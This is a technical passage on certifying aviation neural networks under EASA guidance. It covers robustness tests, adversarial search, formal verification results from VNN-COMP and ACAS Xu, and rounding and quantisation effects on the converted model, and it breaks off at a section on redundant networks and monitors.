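Under IMP-09 and IMP-10, the applicant has to repeat both checks on the converted model that runs on the aircraft. The guidance on IMP-10 no longer mentions adversarial tests, although conversion changes the rounding and could create new weak points.

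Other sources define stability and robustness differently. According to the MLEAP Consortium, existing ISO and IEC standards use "robustness" for performance under both ordinary and adverse inputs. In a newer draft, ISO/IEC define stability as the ability "to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". By that definition, a network is unstable if a specified perturbation, which could be heavy snow, moves its position estimate by even one centimetre. Gariel and colleagues define stability partly as being robust to small variations. An applicant who writes only that a network "is robust" has therefore not made a testable claim.

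LM-12 is also hard to satisfy because it covers the whole ODD, while each test covers one input and, at best, its surroundings. Gariel and colleagues call robustness across the whole ODD global and robustness around a single input local, and they consider global robustness the kind a certifiable system needs. Galibert and colleagues found that most properties engineers can verify today are local, except for models with few inputs.

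### Noise, blur, weather and light

To test robustness to noise, engineers add a random number to each pixel of an image, run the network and record how far the output moves. They repeat this with many random draws and with images from every part of the ODD. For blur, they replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, in all directions to imitate poor focus or along a line to imitate vibration. They can then increase the noise or blur until the output leaves its limits, which shows how much margin the network had.

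If the output for one image stays within ε in 299 random draws of noise, engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such draws would move it outside that limit. This is good evidence about typical noise on that image, but it does not rule out a rare harmful pattern.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a larger test of this kind, designed for monitors that recognise unsuitable images in flight. It uses LARD, a public dataset of runway images for landing approaches. The team took 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from training and produced 33,180 altered versions by applying brightness changes, two types of blur, fog and Gaussian noise, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so checking them against the ODD could not reveal the alterations.

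Fog is harder to simulate than noise because its effect depends on distance. Suppose visibility is 3,000 metres, meaning that an object at that distance keeps 5% of its contrast. If the near end of a runway is 1,000 metres away, it keeps 37%, while the far end, another 3,000 metres on, keeps less than 2%. A filter that adds grey evenly across the picture reduces contrast equally at both ends, so a network that passes a test with this filter may still make errors on a runway whose far end has disappeared.

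A simulator can render the fog and the sun from the geometry of the scene, and real flights can confirm some of the results. Testers calculate performance for each condition and compare it with the level required for that condition. A pass supports a claim about the tested conditions as that simulator renders them. *LARD 2.0* (2026), an extended version of the dataset, covers airports with several runways and combines several simulators and virtual globes. Testers can use it to check how much a result depends on the image source.

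The MLEAP project ran similar tests on a network that detects dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, blurring the images in several directions and changing their brightness. The MLEAP Consortium (2024) reported in a presentation that performance fell sharply for one class of dent and less for another.

The project also tested two networks that transcribe air traffic control speech, using 3,595 recordings sped up in steps of 5%. Both performed reasonably well until the recordings were about 25% shorter, after which one of them, Kaldi, got worse faster than the other. The team then tested Kaldi on speakers with German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents. Even at normal speed, the average word error rate was between 0.88 and 0.91, against a target of 0.10, which is a more serious problem than sensitivity to speed. The consortium describes the results for German speakers as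 less sensitive to small changes in speed, but Kaldi was already getting nearly every word wrong, so its results had little room to get worse. The consortium adds that changing the speed alone is not enough to assess robustness, and that testing accents requires new recordings, which can have their own biases.

Brat describes a NASA case study that tested a network for identifying a path in images on data outside its training distribution. The team built a series of test sets increasingly far from the training data and looked for the point where performance fell off. This shows how far images can differ from the training data in the chosen way before performance falls. Performance could fall much sooner on images that are unfamiliar in a different way.

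### Geometric changes and the search for the worst case

Roll is easy to reproduce, because rolling a camera about its viewing direction simply rotates the picture. The aircraft's position does not change, so the tester still knows the right answer. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a system in which a network finds the four corners of a runway and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. They call the system robust for an image if

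max over θ of ‖estimated position − true position‖ ≤ 1,000 metres

where θ is the roll angle, or the roll angle and the contrast together. This is close to robustness in EASA's sense, since it compares the output with the truth and not with an earlier output.

To find the maximum, a tester could try every whole degree from −15° to 15°. If the error can change by at most 50 metres per degree, the error at any angle in between is at most 25 metres larger than the largest error measured. This limit on the rate of change is a local Lipschitz constant. With it, 31 tests are enough to bound the error over the whole range, but in practice nobody knows the constant for such a system.

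Theau and Ducoffe compared three ways to search without it. Random search tries random angles. Gradient search calculates whether a slightly larger or smaller angle would increase the error, moves that way, and repeats. GeoRobust divides the range into three parts and tests the middle of each, here −10°, 0° and 10°. For any assumed constant L, the error within a part can be no higher than the error at its middle plus L times half its width. GeoRobust then subdivides every part that has the highest limit for some value of L, so it examines both large unexplored parts and small parts where the error is high.

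The searches covered 100 images from the second version of LARD. Gradient search did no better than random search when only roll varied, and did worse when contrast varied too. The error has many local peaks, and gradient search stops at the nearest one. GeoRobust found the most failures at every range of angles. With roll up to 10° and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original, the median error found by gradient search levelled off at about 500 metres, while the median found by GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image. A developer who relied on gradient search would have considered the system much safer than it is.

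Even without any disturbance, the median error was 5.9% of the distance, more than the whole 5% budget in the example above. The 1,000-metre limit is very generous, since it is at least 38% of the distance at ranges below 2,600 metres. Even so, a roll of about 15° made 90% of the images at those ranges fail. At medium and long range, that took about 30°. The short-range result is serious because a commercial aircraft may bank by 15° in heavy turbulence or a tight approach.

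However, the failures include both missing and wrong positions. If the network lost the runway altogether, Theau and Ducoffe recorded an error of 5,000 metres. A safety assessment would separate these cases, because a landing aid that reports no position is usually less dangerous than one that reports a wrong position. Rotating the images also leaves empty corners, which the software fills with a mirror image of the rest, and a network might react to that artificial scenery.

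Theau and Ducoffe overstate what it shows when a search finds no failure. They describe the angles where their searches found none as a zone of guaranteed robustness, and report that GeoRobust ruled out more than 80% of the range within ten iterations. But the method only sets those parts of the range aside as less promising places to look for a failure. Without a known Lipschitz constant, a narrow peak could still lie between two tested angles. The theoretical guarantee applies only as the number of tests grows without limit, and it assumes that the network keeps following the same runway. That assumption is weakest at airports with several runways, which the new LARD dataset includes. Guaranteeing robustness would require a proof that no violating input exists. A search that finds nothing is still useful evidence, and its strength depends on how well the same search finds known failures.

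### Adversarial inputs without an attacker

Testers usually construct adversarial inputs with the same mathematics as training, but they keep the weights fixed and change the image:

x ← x + η · sign(∂E/∂x)

E is the error and η is a small step. After each step, the program reduces any pixel change larger than δ to δ. Gariel and colleagues consider such a deliberate attack on a camera in flight impossible in practice, because nobody can systematically alter large parts of what the camera sees in the open air.

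The search can still matter, because random noise may produce an input that an attacker can't. Suppose one noise pattern in a billion makes the network misplace the runway. A million random tests would almost certainly miss it, but at ten frames a second an aircraft would meet such a pattern about once in 28,000 hours. If a single wrong output is enough to cause a major failure, that is more often than the limit of once in 100,000 hours for such failures.

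Many adversarial patterns are far rarer than that. For example, a network might simply add up a million pixels, half with a weight of 1 and half with a weight of −1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 typically changes the sum by about 600. The worst pattern within a δ of three raises every pixel with a positive weight by three levels and lowers every other pixel by three, which changes the sum by 3 million. Random noise would have to deviate by 5,000 standard deviations to match this, which will never happen. A search over individual pixels can therefore lead to the rejection of a network that would be safe in service.

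The MLEAP project encountered this problem with a small network that recognises craters in space images. The project used two formal methods to check the network's stability on 1,312 images when every pixel may change.

| Largest change in any pixel | Shown stable, first method | Shown stable, second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 brightness level | 1,129 (86%) | 1,212 (92%) |
| 2 brightness levels | 72 (5%) | 157 (12%) |

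Both methods use approximations and can leave a stable image unconfirmed, so these figures do not mean that the network fails on most images when pixels change by two levels. The MLEAP Consortium asks whether the low figures reflect a true vulnerability or a limitation of the methods, and suggests searching for adversarial inputs near the unconfirmed images. Finding one would show that the network is unstable at that image. If the search found none near an image, the applicant could claim neither stability nor instability for it.

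The consortium is less careful about collision-avoidance networks. It considers LM-12 almost satisfied for them because they are piecewise linear, meaning that their output consists of straight segments. But a segment can be extremely steep, and the final choice between manoeuvres still changes abruptly.

For an aircraft, it is usually more informative to search over a few physical quantities, such as roll, contrast or the position of dirt on the lens. An aircraft that banks to 12° passes through every smaller angle on the way, so if the network fails at 7°, the aircraft will encounter that failure.

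Adversarial searches can also reveal what a network relies on. If the most effective change to an image alters the grass and leaves the sign untouched, the developer has found an incidental cue. Developers can also find labelling errors by measuring how much disturbance each example can take. The MLEAP project found one this way with a network that classifies heartbeats.

### Centreline tracking with a dirty lens

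A camera-based taxiing system shows how a disturbance to the image affects the aircraft's movement. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) examines two networks used to keep an unmanned aircraft in the middle of a runway. As in the runway alignment system of Paul and colleagues, each network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance and heading relative to the centreline, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer.

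Each test was a complete flight simulator run of about three minutes. Trying dirt in 400 positions on the lens would take 20 hours per network, and repeating this for four lighting conditions and five sizes of dirt would take more than two weeks. He and Schumann therefore used a tool called SYSAI, which fits a statistical model to the runs so far, picks the next run expected to be most informative, and updates the model with the result. This produces a map of where the system performs well and where it does not.

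On clean images, the first network was good overall but slightly biased on one side of the centreline. The second was better on that side but had large errors far from the centreline on the other. Both still steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated their errors. The second network might have failed a requirement based only on its output, even though the aircraft did not need that requirement to be met.

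When dirt covered part of the image, the first network still performed better on average than the second, but dirt in certain places made it unable to keep the aircraft on course. The second network was much less sensitive to where the dirt was. A controller can correct brief errors as new frames arrive, but dirt stays in place and can bias the estimate in the same direction in every frame. The tolerance ε therefore has to be smaller for lasting disturbances than for random noise.

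He and Schumann present most results as plots and give few numbers, so their study does not supply a failure rate. Their statistical model also estimates performance between the runs it was fitted to, so it could miss a small critical spot on the lens. They use the maps to decide when to switch between the two networks in flight, which helps only if an onboard system can detect the dirt.

### Retraining on hard cases

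EASA suggests adding the adversarial inputs to the training data and retraining the model to make it more robust. In the usual version of this method, the training program searches for a damaging change to each example, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer on the changed example. Developers can do the same with roll, blur or dirt.

Training on worst-case changes to the input can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a sign detector can use either the shape of a sign, which gives the right answer on 95% of images, or a faint texture, which gives it on 99%. Ordinary training favours the texture. If small changes to the pixels can reverse the texture, worst-case training will favour the shape. The network then resists those changes, but its error rate on clean images rises from 1% to 5%.

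Some kinds of added data avoid this loss. In an MLEAP trial with small pictures of clothing, training on altered copies, including rotations of up to 10°, improved performance and stability. Mild, realistic changes give the network more examples of the task, while worst-case changes may take away cues that helped it. EASA's guidance sets no limit on the loss, so the developer should measure performance on clean images before and after retraining, separately for each condition.

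Retraining produces a different network, so the earlier test results apply only to the old one. Suppose the old detector missed 20 of 1,000 signs and the new one misses 15. The new detector may have corrected 15 of the old errors and made ten new ones, on signs that the safety engineers believed it could read. The adversarial inputs are also specific to the network that the program searched. If the new network handles all of them correctly, it has learned those examples, but the developer still has to run another search to find the new network's weak points.

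Developers therefore have to restart the tests under LM-12 and LM-13, the search for emerging properties, and any count of failure-free hours. They can at least keep the test set independent by searching for hard cases in a separate pool of images.

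## Proving properties and keeping them on aircraft hardware

A search for hard cases can show that a network fails, but if it finds nothing, a failure may still lie between the inputs it tried. For some networks, formal verification can rule that out. A program called a verifier takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to establish whether

f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X.

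The verifier may prove the statement, refute it with a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or run out of time. X usually contains too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier has to calculate with sets of inputs. The developer must then show that a property proved for the trained model still holds for the inference model, whose weights and arithmetic may differ.

### A proof for a network with two units

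The following network computes the distance between two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1. As before, r replaces negative numbers with zero.

f(x₁, x₂) = r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁)

Two such numbers cannot be more than 1 apart, so a reasonable requirement is that f never exceeds 1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. The sum inside each unit lies between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and f lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same two inputs, which prevents them from both reaching 1 at once.

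Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and f equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first unit outputs 0 and f equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds. Verifiers automate this method, which is called branch and bound. They calculate a bound on the output, and wherever it is too loose, they split the problem and calculate again.

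A tighter bound can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, r(s) never rises above the straight line (s + 1)/2. Putting this line in place of both units gives

f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, still depend on x₁ and x₂. This method is called linear bound propagation. The terms rarely cancel so completely in larger networks, and the fastest tools combine linear bound propagation with splitting.

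If the requirement were that f never exceeds 0.9, the input (1, 0) would refute it, because the output there is 1. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but checking a proof is much harder.

### Why the cost grows

A unit is undecided if its sum can be negative for some inputs in X and positive for others. Each undecided unit may force a split into two cases, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

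Verifiers usually need far fewer cases, because bounds show which case applies to many units without a split. If the sum inside a unit lies between 0.2 and 0.9 for every input in X, the unit always passes it on, so no split is needed. Each split also narrows the bounds on later units. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to show which case applied to all the others.

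The size of X therefore matters as much as the size of the network. Most units are decided from the start if X contains only tiny changes to one image, but nearly all of them may be undecided if X covers a whole operational design domain (ODD). For a network with few inputs, the verifier can also divide X into boxes. Cutting each of five input ranges into ten gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can handle, but halving the range of each pixel in a 64 by 64 image gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, which is too many to check.

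### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft and advises on turns. Its original table needs more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers first replaced it with a single network. To make it faster, they then divided the task among 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

The table has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The researchers chose nine values for the time and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations of these values with the five possible previous advisories. Each network receives the other five inputs and has six hidden layers with 300 units in total. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory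 with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

Developers had tested earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that this is not enough for networks, since a fault could lie between any two simulated states. They wrote ten properties and a verifier, Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from the ReLU of its input, which is the input itself if positive and zero otherwise. It repairs these mismatches one at a time, and considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only after repairing that unit five times.

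The table compares their results with those of PyRAT, a newer verifier, as reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition numbers its problems without naming the property, so the table matches problems to properties by their order.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks in 110 hours; no answer for 4 | Proved for all 45, in 1 to 3 seconds each |
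| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved in 5.4 hours | Proved in 3.2 seconds |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 10.3 seconds |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer | Refuted in 1.8 seconds |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted in 11 hours | Refuted in 1.4 seconds |
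| 9. Intruder near, previously "weak right": "strong left" | Proved in 28 hours | Proved in 2.1 seconds |
| 10. Intruder far away, previously "strong left": "clear of conflict" | Proved in 5.5 hours | Proved in 1.6 seconds |

The two refuted properties in the table concern large vertical separation. The counterexample to property 8 is an input on which the network and the original lookup table disagreed. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to remove it by retraining. Property 7 remained open in 2017 because it covers the network's whole input range. A counterexample found later shows that this network can order a strong turn when the intruder is well above or below, which is a needless alert rather than a missed one.

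Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex refuted it for 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that these violations were later found acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. In effect, someone changed the requirement after seeing the result. This can be right, but on a certification project the safety engineers would have to decide that.

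Properties 3 and 4 forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. Property 3 covers only encounters in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time, so the advice could hardly make a difference. These encounters also make up only about one part in 40 million of the input range in property 7. The proof rules out an absurd output but is almost no evidence that the system prevents collisions. Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to verify that aircraft following the advice stay apart.

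### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams with 13 tools, and 30 sets containing 3,618 problems. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182.

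The next table gives its results on some of the sets. The time limit is the average per problem.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
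| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every problem on it. Some of those problems change only a single pixel, which leaves most units decided. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer problems and left out those that a simple method could already solve. Another problem set, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

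Formal verification therefore now works for more than toy networks, but the proofs for large image networks still cover only small changes around individual images. In 2024, EASA considered formal methods promising evidence of robustness but limited to local evaluations, and that limit remains for camera images.

Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this reduces accuracy. One 2026 set of 60,000 problems uses six such networks. On small colour photographs, the standard-width network trained to withstand changes of up to 2 in 255 brightness levels is right 83.5% of the time, and α,β-CROWN could prove both the right answer and its stability for 66.0% of the images. For changes of up to 8 levels, these figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. A sign detector that must find 95% of the signs could not meet that requirement with such a loss of accuracy. Even with 1,000 seconds per image,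 the tool left 2,994 of the 60,000 problems undecided.

### Networks for maintenance, taxiing and landing

*IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report published by EASA and Collins Aerospace in April 2023, examines how formal methods could support learning assurance, particularly for neural networks. Its example is a network that predicts the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing or pump, from sensor readings over time. Mechanics could then replace the part when its condition requires it rather than at fixed intervals. Collins Aerospace (2023) says one result of the project was a proposal to use formal methods as a means of compliance for several key certification objectives. EASA also says the project identified these methods as an efficient way to meet objectives in its concept paper.

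Collins also gave VNN-COMP three convolutional networks for this task, with three kinds of property:

- If 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%, the prediction moves by no more than a stated amount.
- If readings shift by 5% to 20% in the direction of more wear, the predicted life does not increase.
- If the readings lie in given ranges, the prediction lies in a given range.

Seven tools settled all 62 problems in 2026, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. Properties of the first two kinds apply only around particular test points, while those of the third kind can cover part of an ODD. When a property is refuted, an engineer still has to judge whether the counterexample could occur in practice. If it raises one temperature reading by 40% for a single moment and changes nothing else, a real bearing may never produce it. The developer can then exclude such inputs from X, giving a physical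 reason, and run the proof again.

Verifying a camera-based system takes an extra step, because nobody can describe "all images of this taxiway" as a range for each pixel. One VNN-COMP problem set avoids this by placing a second network in front of the controller to generate images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 problems in the set, proving that the steering output stays close to a simple linear formula in 59 regions and disproving it in one.

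Such a proof covers ranges of positions and headings, which is much closer to an ODD than noise on a single image. But it applies only to images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce images of wet taxiways, the proof doesn't cover them. The developer also has to show separately that generated images match real ones.

The competition has no comparable result for a complete landing system. A proof for the system tested by Theau and Ducoffe would have to bound the position error through both the network and the geometric solver. The nearest competition problem uses a small object detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. Its property requires only that at least one predicted box still identifies the right object after a small change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. A landing aid would need a much stronger property, because a box can identify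 a runway correctly and still be several pixels out of place.

A larger Collins network in the competition has 1.8 million weights and 1.2 million inputs, about as many values as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. Four tools refuted all six of its properties. Finding failures in a network of this size is therefore already practical, even where it is impractical to prove that there are none.

### What a proof about one image says about the ODD

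A proof of stability around one image usually covers every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most, say, three brightness levels. Such a proof is much stronger than a test with random noise, because it rules out the rare harmful patterns that random draws would miss. But like any evidence of stability, it does not show that the network's answer is right.

The proof also does not cover the next camera frame. If the camera from the earlier example takes ten frames a second on an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second, each edge of a runway 1,000 metres away moves by about 0.3 pixels between frames. If the grass has a brightness of 80 and the painted edge 200, a pixel on the boundary changes by about 38 levels, more than twelve times the change the proof covers.

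A developer could try to cover the movement with many overlapping proofs. In a VNN-COMP problem set for indoor robots, the camera can move by up to a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by up to 0.00025 degrees, and the best tools proved 93 of 100 properties. At that scale, a developer would need 50,000 proofs to cover one metre of movement in one direction for a single scene.

An experiment by Katz and colleagues shows how quickly proof time can grow with the size of the input region. They chose five arbitrary inputs to one ACAS Xu network and asked whether the advisory stays the same when each input value may change by up to δ. Reluplex proved that it does at all five inputs for δ = 0.01, but at only three for δ = 0.1. At one of those three, the proof took 6 seconds for the smaller δ and about four hours for the larger. They also tried to prove stability for all inputs at once by comparing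 two copies of a network on neighbouring inputs. This method doubles the number of units and removes the restriction to a small region, and it succeeded only on small networks.

Proofs around individual images are more useful as improved tests. Suppose a developer draws 299 independent images that represent the ODD and proves stability around every one. Then, with 95% confidence, the network is stable around at least 99% of such images. The proofs remove the uncertainty about noise on each sampled image, but not the uncertainty about other images or about whether the sample represents operation. This would be reasonable evidence for objective LM-12, on stability, though it would not cover the ODD completely, as the objective's wording suggests it should.

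Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so a property can cover the whole input range, as property 7 does. Developers of such small networks can reasonably aim for proofs over the entire ODD, and an authority could reasonably expect them.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs treat the network as a formula with exact real numbers, but computers round. The usual 32-bit format stores about seven decimal digits. It can store 16,777,216 exactly, but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to the smaller number changes nothing. The order of additions therefore affects the result:

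(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Such extreme cases are rare in a network, but smaller rounding errors occur in every layer. If a unit adds n products one after another, the error is at most roughly n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 50 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the bound is about 0.0003. Later layers can enlarge the error. A developer who can show that the total error never exceeds 0.01 can still use a proof in exact arithmetic if it shows that the network meets the requirement with a margin of more than 0.01.

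Verifiers also round numbers in their calculations. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if it exceeded one in a million, but they acknowledge this does not guarantee a correct result. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

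Rounding also affected how VNN-COMP judged its entries. Earlier organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be marked correct. In 2026 the organisers checked the inputs exactly and ran every network in one fixed software environment. They put counterexamples that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category and no longer counted them against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that results for cases very close to the limit can still change with the details of the calculation.

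Verifiers can also contain mistakes. In the main track, the organisers recorded 94 of NeuralSAT's answers, and one of the winner's, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, of which α,β-CROWN could settle only 123. ACT's result could be a real advance or the product of a fault in the tool. Nobody found a counterexample, but the α,β-CROWN team had left out most problems with easily found counterexamples when it assembled the set, so the set is a poor test of whether a tool's proofs are correct. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets.

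The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A good competition record is useful evidence for such a tool, but DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool if they rely on its results without checking them. Running two independently built verifiers would help. It would be better for verifiers to produce proofs that a much simpler program can check. The competition's organisers name this as a long-term goal.

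### From the trained model to the aircraft

Before the network can fly, engineers convert it in several steps. They freeze the weights and remove everything used only for training. They translate the file into a format that the aircraft's computer can use, and often simplify the arithmetic to save memory and time. They then turn the result into software or a hardware circuit. EASA's guidance has an objective for each way these steps could change the network's behaviour.

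| Objective | What the applicant has to do | Possible evidence for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimisation, and validate its effect on behaviour and performance | Outputs compared before and after each step, with the tools and versions used |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no step has damaged the properties the model must keep | Proofs repeated on the converted model |
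| IMP-07 | Assess how the training platform differs from the one used to verify the inference model | An analysis of the mathematical libraries on both |
| IMP-09 | Verify the stability of the inference model | Camera-noise tests repeated on the inference model |

EASA expects applicants to need specific methods, such as formal methods, for IMP-06. It waives IMP-07 if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target platform. This is attractive for ACAS Xu because repeating a proof takes seconds, although the verifier would have to model the platform's arithmetic.

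Existing hardware guidance covers custom chips and programmable circuits, but EASA says that graphics processors and other AI accelerators need new guidance. The order of additions can vary on these processors, and complex interference between their parallel parts can make a network's longest running time hard to establish.

Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits, is one of the most common ways to save memory. A simple version rounds every weight to a multiple of a fixed step. Suppose a trained version of the distance network has slightly imperfect weights:

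f(x₁, x₂) = r(0.97x₁ − 0.98x₂) + r(0.98x₂ − 0.97x₁)

The network's highest output is 0.98, so it meets the requirement to stay at or below 1. Storing the weights in 4 bits, in steps of 0.15, rounds the weight 0.97 to 0.90 and 0.98 to 1.05. This raises the highest output to 1.05, which violates the requirement. It also raises the computed distance between two inputs of 1 from 0.01 to 0.15, when it should be 0.

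Real projects usually use finer steps, but they also have many more weights. With steps of 0.01, rounding changes each weight by at most 0.005. If a unit has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, these changes typically shift its sum by about 0.09, because most of them cancel. In the worst case, all the changes have the same sign and shift the sum by 5. Tests on ordinary images will mostly show small shifts, and only an analysis of the actual weights can rule out a large one.

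EASA treats quantisation and pruning, which removes weights or units, as changes that may affect behaviour. Under objective LM-06, the applicant has to assess them in the training phase, so that the later tests apply to the changed model. But EASA also allows the choice of a fixed-point number format as an optimisation during implementation, although converting weights to that format is a kind of quantisation. Which phase a change belongs in depends on whether it stays within the tolerances that the applicant sets under IMP-01. A cautious developer would quantise before running the final tests and proofs.

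### Exact and approximate reproduction

A developer can aim for exact reproduction, in which the inference model gives the same results as the trained model, bit for bit. All test results from the trained model, except timing, then apply to the inference model. Integer arithmetic makes exact reproduction easier because adding whole numbers in a different order does not change the sum, as long as the numbers fit in the memory allotted to them.

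However, coarse rounding inside a network can make proofs harder. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses traffic sign classifiers that round most of their weights to +1 or −1. The tools refuted up to 36 of its 45 properties but proved none. A developer may therefore have to choose between a network that is easy to reproduce and one that is easy to verify.

Approximate reproduction allows the two models to differ by a tolerance τ:

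|inference output − trained output| ≤ τ for every input in the ODD

If a proof for the trained model leaves a margin larger than the tolerance τ, the property also holds for the inference model. A smaller margin does not guarantee this, as the quantised distance network shows. Its sums differ from the original ones by at most 0.07x₁ + 0.07x₂, so its output differs by at most 0.14. A developer who had set τ at 0.15 would have accepted it, but it breaks the requirement because the original proof had a margin of only 0.02.

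For a runway detector, developers might take τ from the error budget. In the earlier example, noise could move each corner by 0.3 pixels at 3,000 metres. If the developer reserves 0.1 pixels of this for the conversion, 0.2 remain for noise. Developers usually check τ by back-to-back testing. Suppose the original and converted models agree to within 0.1 pixels on all of 10,000 independent images. With 95% confidence, larger differences occur on less than 0.03% of such images, but at ten frames a second that could still mean about eleven an hour.

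A proof could replace this estimate with a guarantee for every input in X. VNN-LIB 2.0, the new VNN-COMP specification format, can describe several networks in one problem, so a developer could use a verifier to check whether the trained and converted models ever differ by more than τ. Proving this is harder than proving a property of one network because the verifier has to handle the units of both.

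If the network chooses between actions, even a small τ can change the result. Suppose a collision-avoidance network gives "clear of conflict" a score of 0.500 and "weak left" a score of 0.503. The network selects the action with the lower score, so the aircraft flies straight on. If conversion raises the first score by 0.002 and lowers the second by the same amount, the scores become 0.502 and 0.501, and the aircraft turns left. A reversal is impossible only if the gap between the scores exceeds 2τ. Developers should therefore look for inputs with smaller gaps and ask the safety engineers whether either advisory would be acceptable for those inputs.

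In ACAS Xu, a decision reversed by rounding may also persist. The previous advisory determines which of the 45 networks the system uses next, and most of them tend to repeat that advisory. A rounding error in one cycle can therefore make the aircraft continue a turn that the trained model would not have started. To detect this, developers have to run the trained and rounded models through complete encounters, because comparing their outputs on separate inputs would show only the first difference.

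## Redundant networks and monitors where proof is missing

No available method can prove that a neural network using camera images finds every sign or runway in its operational design domain (ODD). Developers can instead design the rest of the system so that a wrong output does little harm, for example by adding a second network, a monitor or a simple backup. This is called architectural mitigation, and Dmitriev and colleagues rely on it for the Level C objectives that their runway-sign networks cannot meet. It works only if the added part rarely fails when the network does.

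### Two Level D items for one Level C function

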